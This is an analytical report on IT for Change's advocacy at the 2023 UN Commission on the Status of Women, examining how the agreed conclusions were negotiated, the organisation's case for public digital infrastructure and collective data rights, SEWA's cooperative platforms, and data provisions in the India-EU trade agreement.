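# IT for Change at the 2023 UN Commission on the Status of Women: technology, gender, AI and data

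## What is the Commission on the Status of Women, and how did IT for Change take part in 2023?

The Commission on the Status of Women is the United Nations body in which governments negotiate policy on gender equality. It dates from 1946, reports to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) and meets in New York every March. Its 67th session (CSW67) ran from 6 to 17 March 2023, and its priority theme was innovation, technological change and education in the digital age. IT for Change is a non-profit in Bengaluru, India, that works on digital technology, social justice and gender. It was among the organisations that tried to influence the session's outcome, and its main complaint was that governments talked about getting more women into the digital economy but hardly discussed who owns and controls it.

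### Who negotiates, and what the result is worth

Forty-five states sit on the Commission at any one time, but according to UN Women's official session page, *CSW67 (2023)* (2023), all UN member states negotiated the 2023 text. An ECOSOC resolution requires this openness. A US delegate quoted the resolution in 2026 when objecting to that year's text, according to a United Nations transcript.

The session produces a document called the agreed conclusions, which analyses the year's theme and recommends actions for governments, international bodies, civil society and others. It is not legally binding. Susan H. Lee, who wrote a guide to the process for the US Women's Caucus in March 2023, contrasts it with CEDAW, the UN treaty on discrimination against women, which binds the countries that have joined it. Lee says governments respect the conclusions mainly because they want to look good to other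 governments and to bodies such as the World Bank. This gives the conclusions modest force, which depends on someone monitoring whether governments follow them. Cai Yiping, a Chinese feminist, sits on the executive committee of DAWN (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), a network of feminist scholars and activists from the global South. In DAWN's *Towards Feminist Digital Justice* (2023), Cai calls the Commission a norm-setting forum whose texts women's groups can use to monitor their own governments long after the session ends.

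In 2023, the Commission's practice was to adopt the text by consensus, so one determined government could hold up a sentence or the whole document. The Commission kept to this practice until 2026, when the United States forced a vote, the first in the Commission's history according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Amnesty International's *States overwhelmingly back UN roadmap on women’s rights and access to justice* (2026) reported that 37 members voted in favour, six abstained and only the United States voted against.

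Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no vote at the Commission. Article 71 of the UN Charter allows ECOSOC to consult them, and DAWN counts 6,110 that held active consultative status in April 2022. This status lets an organisation submit a written statement and attend the session, but the negotiators meet behind closed doors, and Lee describes news of their progress leaking out through friendly delegations. Most NGO activity at a session therefore takes place outside the negotiations. CSW67 had 205 side events on UN premises and 700 parallel events elsewhere. Travelling to New York takes money and a US visa, and *Protest+power* (2023), from the campaign group Whose Knowledge?, complains that this keeps out many of the collectives with the most at stake.

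### The drafting of the 2023 text

Work on the theme began five months before the session. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, convened an online meeting of experts from 10 to 13 October 2022. Its *Expert Group Meeting report* puts the number of experts at 45. UN Women's *CSW67 Expert Group Meeting* lists two background papers, fifteen expert papers, one of them from IT for Change, and six contributions from UN bodies. The experts' findings contributed to the UN Secretary-General's report on the theme, which supplied much of the zero draft, the first negotiating text. The Commission's Bureau, five diplomats whom the Commission elects to run its affairs, issued the zero draft on 1 February 2023. Mathu Joyini of South Africa chaired the Bureau that year.

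The zero draft, the Commission on the Status of Women's *Innovation and technological change, and education in the digital age* (2023), is helpful to an outsider because a note after each paragraph gives the origin of the wording. It has 84 paragraphs and sub-paragraphs. Twenty are marked "verbatim", meaning that the Bureau copied them from the conclusions of an earlier session. Another 24 adapt older UN texts, often adding little more than the name of the new theme. The remaining 40 draw on the Secretary-General's report, and 30 of those are recommendations that the Bureau took, in order, from a single list in the report. An idea that got onto that list in the autumn or winter therefore entered the negotiations without any government having to propose it, while an idea left off the list needed a sponsor.

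Governments then had a few weeks to propose changes, and they proposed many. In the first revision, the Commission on the Status of Women's *CSW67 agreed conclusions* (2023), dated 1 March, one paragraph on adolescent girls merges what appear to be six separate proposals. A second revision followed on 12 March, near the middle of the session. By then, square brackets marked the wording still in dispute, which the negotiators had to settle.

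The Commission finished in the early hours of Saturday. UN Women gives 17 March as the date of adoption, but the final version of the *CSW67 agreed conclusions* is marked 18 March, 3:20 a.m. No interpreters were available at that hour, and the Commission agreed to finish in English only, according to the United Nations' *After Lengthy Negotiations, Commission on Status of Women Concludes 2023 Session* (2023). The text then went to ECOSOC.

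### Why old wording has the advantage

UN negotiators use the term "agreed language" for wording that governments have already accepted by consensus in an earlier document. Lee notes that such wording carries special weight. A government that accepted a sentence last year will struggle to explain why it can't accept the same sentence now. Where adoption requires consensus, every delegation can bargain over every word of a new sentence.

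In the 2023 revisions, the first eleven paragraphs all come from earlier sessions. They were already marked "Closed para" in the version of 1 March, five days before the session opened, and were unchanged in the version of 12 March. The new paragraphs on digital technology stayed open. Paragraph 12 mixes old and new wording. It recalls the Beijing Platform for Action, which governments adopted at the UN's 1995 women's conference and which says women should take part in technology from design through to monitoring and evaluation. The revision of 1 March added "governance and regulation" to that list. In the *CSW67 agreed conclusions* of 12 March, those words are in square brackets, as are "full", "conception" and "implementation", which were also added to the Beijing wording.

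Over time, the same habit can help newcomers. Once a phrase is in, it is difficult to remove at later sessions because delegations quote it word for word as proof of its legitimacy, according to a 2026 opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post. This is why diplomats will spend hours on one adjective, and why a campaigner might reasonably count half a sentence as a win. But in 2026 a few delegations, led by the United States, tried to reopen language agreed in earlier years, according to a Fòs Feminista statement, though the conclusions still passed.

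### Was this the first session on digital technology?

The campaign group Whose Knowledge? wrote that the Commission had focused its annual session on digital technologies for the first time since 1946. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network that works on internet rights, also called CSW67 the first session with "a specific focus" on gender equality and digital technologies.

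The claim is wrong when put that broadly. In 2003 one of the Commission's themes was women's access to the media and to information and communication technologies, and ECOSOC (2003) endorsed the resulting agreed conclusions that July. They refer to the "digital revolution" and its possible harm to gender equality. Their 24 recommendations include affordable infrastructure for women, more women in technical education, statistics on technology use broken down by sex, and measures against the use of these technologies for sexual harassment and trafficking. The conclusions thus already covered a good part of the 2023 agenda. Kang (2003), the Commission's chair at the time, wrote that it chose the topic partly to contribute to preparations for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Diplomats still argue over the agenda produced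 in Tunis, which sets out the roles of governments, companies and civil society in running the internet. In 2011 the Commission took up a related topic in a session on women and girls in education, training, science and technology (United Nations, 2011).

Narrower versions of the claim are better supported. Cai wrote for DAWN that CSW67 was the first session to discuss digital technology, artificial intelligence and algorithms "comprehensively" in relation to gender equality. The 2003 conclusions do not mention artificial intelligence or algorithms, and they treat technology mostly as something women need access to. In a post that Impakter (2023) reproduced, UN Women described the 2023 agreed conclusions as the first on gender equality in the context of innovation, technological change and education in the digital age. That is true, but it means little more than that no earlier session had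 the same title.

### IT for Change and what it did

IT for Change has consultative status with ECOSOC, so it could take part in its own name. Anita Gurumurthy, its executive director, and her colleague Nandini Chami wrote its expert paper and its essay on the draft text, and both spoke at events linked to the session. The organisation also followed UN digital policy outside the Commission. Twelve days after CSW67 closed, Gurumurthy was due to join a high-level panel in Geneva on the follow-up to WSIS, according to IT for Change's *26th UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development* (2023).

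Several of IT for Change's activities in New York were aimed as much at the Global Digital Compact as at the Commission's own text. The UN Secretary-General had called for this agreement on shared principles of digital cooperation, and its content was still open in March 2023. Generation Equality's *Submission to the Office of the UN Secretary-General’s Envoy on Technology* (2023) gives September 2024 as the planned date of adoption, and governments adopted the Compact that month.

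What the organisation did, in order:

- 10–13 October 2022: Gurumurthy and Chami contributed the paper *Innovation to tackle gender inequality* to UN Women's expert group meeting.
- December 2022: IT for Change (2022) prepared a written statement to the Commission, with demands on data and labour, online violence and the role of the UN.
- Before the session: Gurumurthy and Chami published an essay criticising the draft texts as too narrow. The DataSyn Team, in *A Global Agenda for Feminist Digitality*, IT for Change's newsletter, presented it to readers together with a charter of demands for the Global Digital Compact.
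- 6 March 2023: IT for Change gave a speech at a German-organised event on the opening day.
- 6 March, 4:30 p.m.: DAWN and IT for Change were due to launch a declaration of feminist digital justice at the Salvation Army Auditorium, according to the programme that Generation Equality (2023), a campaign convened by UN Women, put out in advance.
- 9 March: IT for Change launched the charter with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. More than 100 feminist groups, academics and trade unionists had worked on it.
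- 14 March: Gurumurthy spoke about data rights on the Commission's official expert panel, as IT for Change's *ITfC at the UN CSW67 Interactive Expert Panel* (2023) records.
- During the session, on a day that is not clear: Chami spoke at a parallel event on a "digital new deal", which IT for Change sponsored with DAWN, Oxfam, ActionAid and others, according to GI-ESCR's *For a gender-transformative digital new deal*.

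The 6 March launch date for the declaration comes from the advance programme. DAWN later confirmed that the launch took place at CSW67 in March 2023, but did not give the day. The working group behind the declaration had more than 25 feminists according to the programme, and 35 according to DAWN.

The expert paper was the best timed of these efforts because it came before the Secretary-General's report. By the time of the essay, the Bureau had already settled the structure of the draft texts. The New York events ran alongside a closed negotiation, and the panel on 14 March took place two days after the second revision. The events still gave IT for Change an audience that few NGOs get. *Fit for future?* (Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, 2023) reports that Joyini, who chaired the session, and Germany's development minister, Svenja Schulze, both gave keynotes at the charter launch. But giving a keynote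 is not the same as drafting the text, and a parallel event can influence the wording only indirectly.

There is less public evidence that IT for Change worked directly on the text. The copy of the December statement on its website uses the UN's template, with the placeholder "NGO/XX" where the document number belongs. No numbered copy appears to be public, so it is uncertain whether the UN ever circulated the statement. There is also no public record of IT for Change proposing line edits to the zero draft. Other organisations have published theirs. For example, European Women's Lobby's *EWL submits amendments to the CSW draft Conclusions* (2011) contains amendments to the Bureau's draft for the 2011 session. IT for Change's own page on the 2023 session, *UN CSW67* (2023), lists only the expert panel. IT for Change may still have passed wording to a friendly delegation in private.

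## Why did IT for Change say that including women in technology is not enough?

Policy on women and technology usually aims at inclusion, meaning more women online, more girls in science and engineering, and more women in technology jobs. IT for Change supports these goals but objects that inclusion leaves a few large companies in charge of what the industry builds and who profits from it. *Innovation to Tackle Gender Inequality* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2022), a paper for the October expert meeting, makes this case at length. IT for Change's web summary of the paper, which has the same title, calls the usual approach "add and stir", meaning that policymakers add women to the industry and expect the result to be fair.

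A plainer version appeared a year later in *Bridging Divides, Dismantling Power Structures!*, a study for the German development agency GIZ to which the two IT for Change authors contributed. In it, Gahren, Jovičić and Reiter (2023) wrote that digital inclusion "primarily means making the status quo accessible to all". They considered inclusion a crucial step but doubted that women gain enough from joining a system that already exploits them.

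### The argument

IT for Change argued that companies invest where they expect a return, and poor women mostly live and work where returns are low. Telecommunications companies hold back from investing in unprofitable areas. Investment in farm technology goes mainly into connecting farms with buyers, which suits corporate farming, and much less into the knowledge that small farmers need to grow food. Social media companies spend little on moderating sexist abuse in languages with small markets.

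Gurumurthy and Chami argue that when companies do reach women, they often profit from women's data and cheap labour. Menstrual apps collect intimate data about periods and pregnancy, then reuse it for advertising and market research. Their makers avoid the rules for medical devices by presenting the apps as wellness services. AI companies, mostly in the global North, rely on women in the global South to label training data for low pay. Farm platforms follow corporate ideas of productivity, which can make women farmers' knowledge and skills seem irrelevant.

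Companies have answered such criticism with ethics principles and diversity programmes. Gurumurthy and Chami think these change little because the source of revenue stays the same. They say a company will celebrate its LGBTQI users when that attracts an audience but still underfund moderation. They add that Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, run programmes for women sellers that have brought few gains in sales or customers, though they cite no source.

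IT for Change concludes that the state should fund and govern the foundations of the digital economy, an approach it calls public digital innovation. The state can pay for infrastructure that costs a lot at the start and may never make a profit. Companies could still build on this infrastructure, but under public rules.

The argument is weakest at this last step because it offers one remedy for two problems. Public money is a good answer to underinvestment, as it is with rural roads. The misuse of menstrual data seems better addressed by regulation, and Gurumurthy and Chami themselves say that the apps take advantage of weak data protection law. They could reply that a privacy law restrains the big company without giving anyone else the means to compete with it. That is a fair argument for using both public money and regulation, but the 2022 paper doesn't say how much a government could achieve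 with regulation alone.

### How good is the evidence?

Gurumurthy and Chami cite a 2021 UNESCO report that women make up 22% of AI workers worldwide, and a Harvard Business Review figure that women-led start-ups received 2.3% of venture capital in 2020. Both figures are too old to describe the industry in 2026. They also measure a lack of inclusion, so someone who believes in inclusion could quote them to argue that nobody has seriously tried it yet. To show that inclusion isn't enough, it would help to know whether companies with many women in charge treat women's data and labour any better, but Gurumurthy and Chami don't make that comparison.

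The menstrual apps are better evidence because women are the intended customers of a market that forecasters expected to reach $60 billion by 2027, and they still lose control of their data. But for all three of its main examples (the apps, data labelling and farm technology), the paper cites earlier work by IT for Change or by its own authors, in two cases alongside other sources. It also does not estimate how many women each practice affects.

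The paper cites a 2021 report that men were 21% more likely than women to be online worldwide. Gahren and colleagues report that 69% of men and 63% of women were online in 2022, which makes men about 10% more likely. The sources differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap halved in a year. In India, men made up 54% of active internet users in 2022, according to SEWA Cooperative Federation's *Decentralized Digital Inclusion for Women’s Collectives*.

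Gurumurthy and Chami misstate an estimate about women's jobs. They write that 40 to 160 million women "will lose their existing jobs" to technology by 2030, citing UN Women's *The digital revolution* (2020). The range comes from a 2019 study by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, which estimated how many women may need to move to a different occupation by 2030, often a more skilled one, not how many will lose their jobs. McKinsey also expected men and women to lose jobs at similar rates, so the study does little to support the paper's statement that automation will hit women harder.

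An older estimate supports that statement better. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Gender, technology, and the future of work discussion note* quotes research that found that women do more routine tasks than men on average, and that about 180 million women's jobs worldwide were at high risk of displacement. Both estimates predate the AI systems that offices now use, so neither is very useful for judging the situation in 2026.

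### What the state would build, and on what terms

Under the paper's proposal, public money would pay for internet connections, protocols and what the authors call public goods. Protocols are shared technical rules that let different systems work together. With a public payments protocol, for example, a small cooperative's app can take money from customers without the cooperative having to build a payment system or depend on a company that owns one. The public goods are platforms, datasets and AI that anyone can use, especially in fields such as health.

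Infrastructure alone wouldn't help a women's craft group that has no software developer. Gurumurthy and Chami therefore want governments to give small enterprises and cooperatives money and technical help, and to set up platforms with them.

They also want rules against capture, because a large company could take public data, build a product from it and sell the product back to the public. In their example, activists objected to the UK's National Health Service using Palantir, a US data analytics company with ties to the security and defence sectors, to manage patients' data. They also ask who would control an AI system built on women's reproductive health data and whether the local clinic could see the results, but they mostly leave these questions open. The last part of the design is a set of digital rights, including privacy, freedom from online violence, the right to appear in data or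 stay out of it, and the right to a share in the value of data. Elsewhere, IT for Change developed the idea of group rights over data.

The recommendations follow from this design:

- UN bodies should write public digital innovation into the Global Digital Compact, along with development aid to pay for it in poorer countries. They should also start a joint programme to test digital public goods for their effect on women.
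- States should build public data pools, cloud services and online marketplaces, subsidise women's small businesses and cooperatives, and work with local women's organisations. They should also teach digital skills in schools and enforce hiring quotas for women in technology companies.
- Companies should obey data law in every country where they operate and check their business models for human rights risks, using guidance from the UN human rights office.
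- Civil society should watch over all of this and coordinate its efforts from the local to the global level.

The list includes skills training and quotas, which are ordinary inclusion measures, so the authors think inclusion is useful but not enough. The list gives no costs, deadlines or order of priority, so a government that agreed with all of it would still not know what to fund first.

### A domestic worker on two kinds of platform

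Suppose a woman in Ahmedabad, in western India, finds cleaning jobs through a commercial app. The company sets its commission and can raise it. It also holds her job history and customer ratings, so if she leaves, she may have to rebuild her reputation from nothing. She pays for her phone, mobile data and usually her travel, and earns nothing for the hours between bookings.

Gurumurthy and Chami point to the cooperatives of SEWA, the Self-Employed Women's Association, as an alternative. SEWA is a union of about 1.5 million informal workers in India, with its own federation of cooperatives. Its members took up cooperatives after they bargained for minimum wages and contractors stopped giving them work, according to *Strengthening women's cooperatives* (2024), an International Labour Organization (ILO) report that the federation itself prepared with ILO support. Domestic workers have their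 own cooperative, SEWA Homecare. Its members can also save with SEWA's bank and buy low-cost medicine from its health cooperative, services that cleaning apps don't offer.

The most detailed figures on fees come from a different SEWA project, a platform for beauty treatments at home. *We Are Poor but So Many*, the 2018 platform.coop post that the expert paper cites, says SEWA's federation planned to keep 15% of revenue, compared with 30% on commercial platforms. The group that published the post promotes worker-owned platforms and was helping SEWA design this one. If the same rates applied to a 500-rupee cleaning job, the cooperative would take 75 rupees and the company 150.

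The beauty workers also helped design the app. They asked for a panic button, and one of the more experienced workers wanted no individual profiles, so that customers couldn't pick out a particular woman. They were interested in letting a manager follow their location for safety. A cooperative can therefore hold data as sensitive as a company's, but its members own the cooperative and can change its rules, at least if they take part in running it.

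Even this model needed corporate money. The initial capital for the beauty platform came from Godrej Consumer Products, a large Indian company. Other SEWA services rely on donations. An article on Portside reports that parents pay 500 rupees a month for a place at one SEWA childcare centre, which costs 30,000 rupees a month to run and depends on donations.

The beauty platform failed. It was meant to start with 25 women, add another 50 in March 2019 and eventually reach between 500 and 1,000. platform.coop's *Gujarat*, a later survey of cooperatives in the state, says the platform closed after many complaints because the women could not provide the services it advertised. The closure is undated, so Gurumurthy and Chami may not have known of it in October 2022, but they relied on a four-year-old plan to support their statement that SEWA "is building platform marketplaces". SEWA Homecare has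 survived, but it finds most of its customers offline and advertises on JustDial, a commercial directory.

One failed pilot doesn't prove the model can't work, and the survey doesn't explain why the women could not provide the services even after training. But the failure suggests that a lower fee doesn't help a worker if customers are unhappy with the service, and a commercial platform can make many more mistakes before its money runs out. Size is also a difficulty, because a booking app needs enough workers to answer requests quickly and enough requests to keep them busy. Mirai Chatterjee, who chairs the federation, says in the ILO report that most SEWA cooperatives have 100 to 500 members, or fewer.

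The case for public support is fairly strong here, since a state could cover the early losses and supply the technology. Something similar is being tried in Kerala, where the state government set up Kudumbashree, a women's network of more than 4.8 million members. *Kudumbashree's Lunch Bell project and digital solidarity economy in Kerala, India* describes the meal delivery service that the network launched in March 2024. Women deliver the meals, and customers order through the network's own app. It's too early to count this as proof, but the network's size gives it an advantage that SEWA's beauty workers never had.

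### Can women trust the state with it?

States also exclude people and spy on them. Avoiding a state system is harder than deleting a menstrual app, because women can't easily do without a birth certificate or a food ration. UN Women's 2020 paper, cited for the jobs figure, warned that the rights of the most vulnerable are especially at risk when governments automate decisions about welfare.

In an awkward example from the expert paper, Gurumurthy and Chami praise a pilot in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, where the national government and UNICEF linked digital birth registration to the citizen identification number. The pilot aimed to track the ratio of girls to boys in real time so that officials could act in districts where sex-selective abortion is common. Their source is an interview with a specialist at UNICEF, which was a partner in the pilot.

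The purpose is serious, but officials can work out a sex ratio by counting girls and boys, without anyone's identity number. The number may help them avoid counting a child twice. It could also give the state a record linking a particular family to a birth, in a programme that exists because the state suspects some families of illegal abortions. Parents who have no number, or whose record contains an error, might struggle to register their child. There is no public evidence that this happened in the pilot, but a careful designer would want to rule it out beforehand.

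Uttar Pradesh went on to automate birth certificates. In September 2023, Free Press Journal's *UP Becomes First State To Give Birth Certificates To Newborns* reported that 1,000 government health facilities would start issuing them without parents having to apply. UNICEF was again a partner, though it is uncertain whether this grew out of the same pilot. The system takes 17 fields of data from an app that the state's health mission runs to track mothers and newborns. Parents benefit from less paperwork, but the state is reusing health data for a second purpose, which Gurumurthy and Chami strongly object to when a menstrual app does it.

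They do see some of the danger and propose safeguards. Public bodies would have to hold consultations and commission independent assessments before introducing a new system. The law would specify who is liable when a data or AI system causes harm, and set penalties. The public would oversee how companies and agencies use shared data, and the digital rights would apply throughout.

These are sensible rules that many governments don't have, but the paper leaves too much to the government that wants the system. It names no outside body that could stop a project after a bad assessment, and it doesn't guarantee an offline route for people who can't use the digital one. It focuses mainly on the risk that companies will capture public systems, as the Palantir example suggests, and much less on the risk that a state will misuse its own. It also doesn't say whether the Uttar Pradesh pilot went through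 a consultation or an assessment. An independent regulator and a paper form would fit easily into the design, so these gaps are more a reason to amend the proposal than to drop it.

### The case in 2025 and 2026

Chami (2025) made a sharper version of the economic argument in *Diversifying economies in a world of accelerated digitalisation*, a presentation to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The presentation was about developing countries in general and didn't mention women. It criticised "open innovation", the idea that shared data and open-source code will let everyone take part. On this view, a government weighs the benefits of market innovation against harms such as lost privacy and tries to improve the balance.

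Chami replied that the two sides of the sum are connected, because the present kind of innovation damages a society's ability to innovate later. The company with the most data can train the best models, which attract more users, who supply more data, and its rivals fall further behind. Open data can make this worse, presumably because the largest companies are best placed to exploit it. This is a change from Gurumurthy and Chami's 2022 paper, which treated openness as part of what makes innovation public, and it gives the case for public provision a firmer basis than that paper did.

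Chami still wanted publicly financed connections, cloud services and data spaces, but now wanted them under democratic control. A new test, proposed in 2025, would judge any data project by who bears the risks, whether people share the rewards fairly and who can hold the powerful to account. The birth registration pilot would have been a good project to try it on.

IT for Change's *Re-wiring India’s Digitalising Economy for Women’s Rights and Well-being* (2026) is more practical. It summarises a six-year project that built digital tools with three Indian social enterprises, including SEWA. It blames women's exclusion on limited digital access, poor policy and weak institutional support, and hardly touches on corporate power. Its remedy is better knowledge for the enterprises that support women workers, which is closer to inclusion than anything in the 2022 argument. The project counts 1,380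 informal workers with LabourNet, for which it built an app for beauty workers, 400 women farmers with SEWA, and 4,973 farmers with the third enterprise, Vrutti, although the two local figures for Vrutti add up to only 4,573. These figures count women associated with the enterprises, and the overview does not report how many used the tools or whether they earned more.

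## What did IT for Change want for AI and data?

IT for Change wanted people to have collective as well as individual rights over data. One woman's medical record is worth very little to an AI company, but the records of a whole district may be worth a lot. Ordinary privacy law gives the women of that district no joint say in how those records are used. The organisation argued for collective rights around CSW67 in a declaration, a charter and a talk to the Commission. It also applied the idea to a trade agreement between India and the European Union.

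### The declaration and the charter

DAWN and IT for Change's *The Declaration of Feminist Digital Justice* (2023) is a short manifesto with four parts, on the economy, society, the state and digital governance. The working group that wrote it had 36 members, according to IT for Change's *Feminist Digital Justice*, and spent a year and a half on the text. The group was part of a wider project of the Just Net Coalition, a network that campaigns on internet policy.

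The group wanted binding law, rather than voluntary ethics principles, to eliminate social and cultural bias in AI systems and share the gains from AI more fairly. A company that breaks a law can face fines or lose access to a market, while ignoring its own principles may only bring bad press. The declaration doesn't explain what the law would contain. Nobody knows how to remove all bias from an AI system, so a workable law would probably have to require tests and limit how much worse a system may perform for women.

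The group also wanted safeguards wherever governments use digital identity numbers, biometric checks or automated decisions to run welfare, so that nobody unfairly loses a benefit. *A Global Digital Compact for Gender Equality*, Gurumurthy and Chami's charter for the Global Digital Compact, cites a news report about Indian women who could not get a maternity benefit because they had no number in Aadhaar, the national identity system. The declaration again does not say how to achieve its aim. An obvious first step would be a right to have a person review the decision.

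IT for Change argued that large pools of data should be a commons, because the knowledge in them comes from society and shouldn't belong to whichever company collected it. It also argued that peoples should have sovereignty over their data as part of the right to development. A 1986 UN declaration already recognises their sovereignty over natural wealth, and the group wanted to extend this to data.

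Data is only partly comparable to natural wealth, because copying data doesn't use it up the way extracting oil does. If a foreign company copies a hospital's records, the hospital still has them, but the country may lose privacy, bargaining power and the chance to build something from the records first. It is also harder to say where data comes from. Messages between a woman in Kenya and her sister in India produce data about both of them, and both countries could claim it.

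The charter, which Gurumurthy and Chami wrote after consultations in four regions, is more specific and makes three demands. The first is a binding global framework that holds states and companies accountable for violations of women's rights. The second is a "new global social contract", which mostly means money and fairer economic rules for poorer countries. Its targets for 2030 include doubling public digital infrastructure in developing countries and ensuring that half of the value from the digital economy goes to the poorer half of the population. The charter gives no method for measuring that value, and seven years was very little time for such a large change.

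The third demand is to turn the internet and data into commons. The charter would give the first claim on the pooled data to "source communities", the groups whose interactions or territory the data comes from. Women would have an equal right to help manage the data and share in the benefits.

The charter's data commons is more like a village pasture, where the villagers set the rules and outsiders need permission, than like open data, which anyone can download. Participants in the Latin American consultation warned that if data moves freely across borders, most of its value will go to the few companies and states that can process it.

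Gurumurthy took the idea to the Commission's expert panel on 14 March and called for a new class of data rights with individual and collective aspects. According to IT for Change, Gurumurthy also criticised platforms for indiscriminate data mining and AI tools for working poorly for women and non-binary people.

### An example: women's pregnancy records

Suppose public clinics in one Indian district hold pregnancy records for 50,000 women. A company uses the records to train an AI system that predicts which women will develop dangerously high blood pressure, and sells the system to private hospitals. Suppose also that the company asks every woman for consent and respects her answer.

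Consent protects each woman because she learns what the company plans to do with her record and can refuse. If the company passes the record to an advertiser, she has grounds for a complaint. This protection matters a great deal in reproductive health, where a leaked record can reveal an abortion. In *Algorithmic Reproductive Justice*, Fledderjohann, Knowles and Miller (2024) even class growing surveillance and the monetisation of data as forms of structural violence.

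But consent gives women little control over the finished system. If a woman withdraws after training, the company can delete her record, but this doesn't change the trained model, and one record in 50,000 hardly affects it anyway. If she refuses at the start, a hospital can still use the model to make predictions about her, based on data from women who agreed.

She has no bargaining power over money either. If the company paid 5 million rupees for the full set of records, her share would be 100 rupees, which is hardly worth negotiating over, though the whole sum could buy useful equipment for a clinic. The clinic's nurses recorded the data, but the clinic gets nothing unless someone bargains on its behalf, and it may not be able to afford the system.

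Tennison (2023) notes in *Collective, democratic and just* that most data laws and policies around the world have dealt with individual harms and individual rights. A community right would let a body acting for the women of the district set conditions before the company gets the records, or refuse to share them. The body could ask for free use of the system in local clinics, proof that the system works for local women, a ban on sharing predictions with insurers or the police, and part of the revenue. Gurumurthy and Chami asked in 2022 who would control such a system and whether the local clinic would see the results, and a community right is the closest they come to an answer.

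The same body could also approve a use that a particular woman objects to, so a community right should add to her consent, never replace it. That fits Gurumurthy's description of rights that are both individual and collective. Community rights would make research slower and more expensive. To study a rare complication, a developer may need records from a hundred districts, and if each one bargains separately, the system may never get built. IT for Change doesn't say much about this drawback, and pregnant women would bear some of it.

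### The trade agreement between India and the EU

In the speech on 6 March, Chami argued that EU proposals on data flows and open government data would limit India's choices. Unlike the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims, a trade agreement binds the countries that join it. If India promised to let data leave the country freely, a later government would find it hard to reserve health or farm data for local clinics and cooperatives.

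IT for Change's *Civil Society Roundtable Consultation* (2022) gives the fuller argument, using as its main example farming, a key source of income for Indian women. The public sector held most of India's farm data, and the government was setting up an exchange to share it. IT for Change wanted India to be free to offer different terms to different users, including foreign companies, and to regulate exports of the data. It also objected to a ban on demanding source code, a program's human-readable instructions. Regulators might need the code to check whether, for example, a reproductive health app misuses women's data.

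India and the EU have since finished negotiating. The chapter *Digital Trade*, which India's Department of Commerce published in February 2026, is much closer to IT for Change's position than the EU's proposals were.

| What IT for Change objected to in 2022 | The chapter published in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted data flows, with exceptions only for privacy | No promise of free flow. Each side keeps its own rules on transfers of personal data, and the two will reconsider the matter within five years of the agreement taking effect |
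| Open government data for foreign business | Each side decides what to publish, and "shall endeavour" to make that data easy to reuse |
| A ban on demanding source code | The ban remains, with exceptions for regulators, courts and competition authorities |
| A ban on requiring prior authorisation for online services | No such clause |
| A ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions | No such clause |

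*India-EU Free Trade Agreement*, by the Indian think tank CSEP, describes data flows as the most controversial issue and notes that the agreement defers it. There is no public evidence that IT for Change caused the change. The organisation noted in 2022 that India had long opposed a ban on customs duties, so the government did not need persuading on that point at least.

The chapter doesn't oblige India to publish any government data, but the two sides still agree to look for ways to expand its use by business. The article on open data doesn't forbid special terms for foreign companies, although India's commitments on trade in services might.

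The source code ban is the main point still in dispute. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that its exceptions help only after an investigation has begun, so India couldn't routinely audit a risky AI system before it goes on sale. Kushe adds that the EU can still examine AI systems closely under its own AI Act.

The wording seems to allow India more than that. Regulators and certification bodies may demand source code as a condition of sale, for an "inspection or examination" that enforces a law with a legitimate public aim. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those aims, so India could probably require checks before sale if it passed a law to that effect. Kushe's point about evidence is stronger, because the chapter doesn't require companies to keep the logs and old versions of a system that an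 auditor would need.

The agreement is not yet in force. According to Milwaukee Sun's *India-EU FTA*, the EU's ambassador to India, Jean-Eric Paquet, said on 27 November 2026 that the two sides would sign it in Brussels on 16 December. The European Parliament must then approve it. Paquet hoped it would take effect in the first half of 2027. Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026) gives mid-2027.

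### Who speaks for a community, and for the women in it?

In the pregnancy example, it is hard to set up a body that acts for the women of the district because they differ in caste, religion, income and views on abortion. If the village council or the health department takes the role, the people who already run the district will also control its data.

In 2020 a committee appointed by the Indian government, whose members included Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, proposed community rights over non-personal data (data that doesn't identify anyone). A trustee would exercise these rights for the community. Under the committee's definition, almost any group with a shared interest could count as a community, and a ministry could be its trustee. Critics objected that one person would belong to many communities with competing claims, and that a ministry could end up speaking for people who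 had never chosen it.

Gurumurthy and Chami partly answer this in the charter by giving women an equal right to manage community data, which rules out an all-male council, at least on paper. That right doesn't settle how women choose their representatives or what happens when they disagree with each other.

A cooperative or a union such as SEWA would be a better trustee than a ministry, because its members can vote out its leaders. But most women in a district won't be members. It would help to have elected patient representatives and to give each woman the right to withhold her record. Community data rights will remain more a principle than a policy until someone has tried this with real records.

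### Would data sovereignty help governments that spy on people?

A rule that keeps data inside a country makes it harder for foreign companies to get, but leaves it within easy reach of the local police. *EU-India Trade Deal*, from the German left-wing foundation Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, warns that India's own demands in the trade talks would legitimise digital surveillance by the Indian government. The foundation also opposes much of what the EU wanted.

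IT for Change and its partners knew about this risk. The declaration condemns the "surveillance state" and rejects sexual and reproductive surveillance of any group. In the charter, a participant from Asia and the Pacific complains that governments have regulated big technology companies to increase state control of the economy while neglecting citizens' rights. Gurumurthy and Chami therefore call for a "people's sovereignty" under the rule of law, with remedies when states or companies capture digital resources.

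In the trade debate, however, IT for Change made a more conventional request. It wanted the Indian government to restrict access to data in critical sectors, partly to protect the country's long-term economic interests. This gives the power to the state, so people's sovereignty depends on courts and regulators that can restrain the state afterwards. The EU–India chapter lets each side choose its own level of privacy protection, high or low, and doesn't provide those courts and regulators.

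The two aims are compatible if the safeguards are in place first. A country with a strong privacy law and an independent regulator can store health data within its borders with little added risk. Where the police can read any data they like, women may be safer with their records on a foreign server, even if a foreign company profits from them.

### Does rejecting multistakeholder governance weaken civil society?

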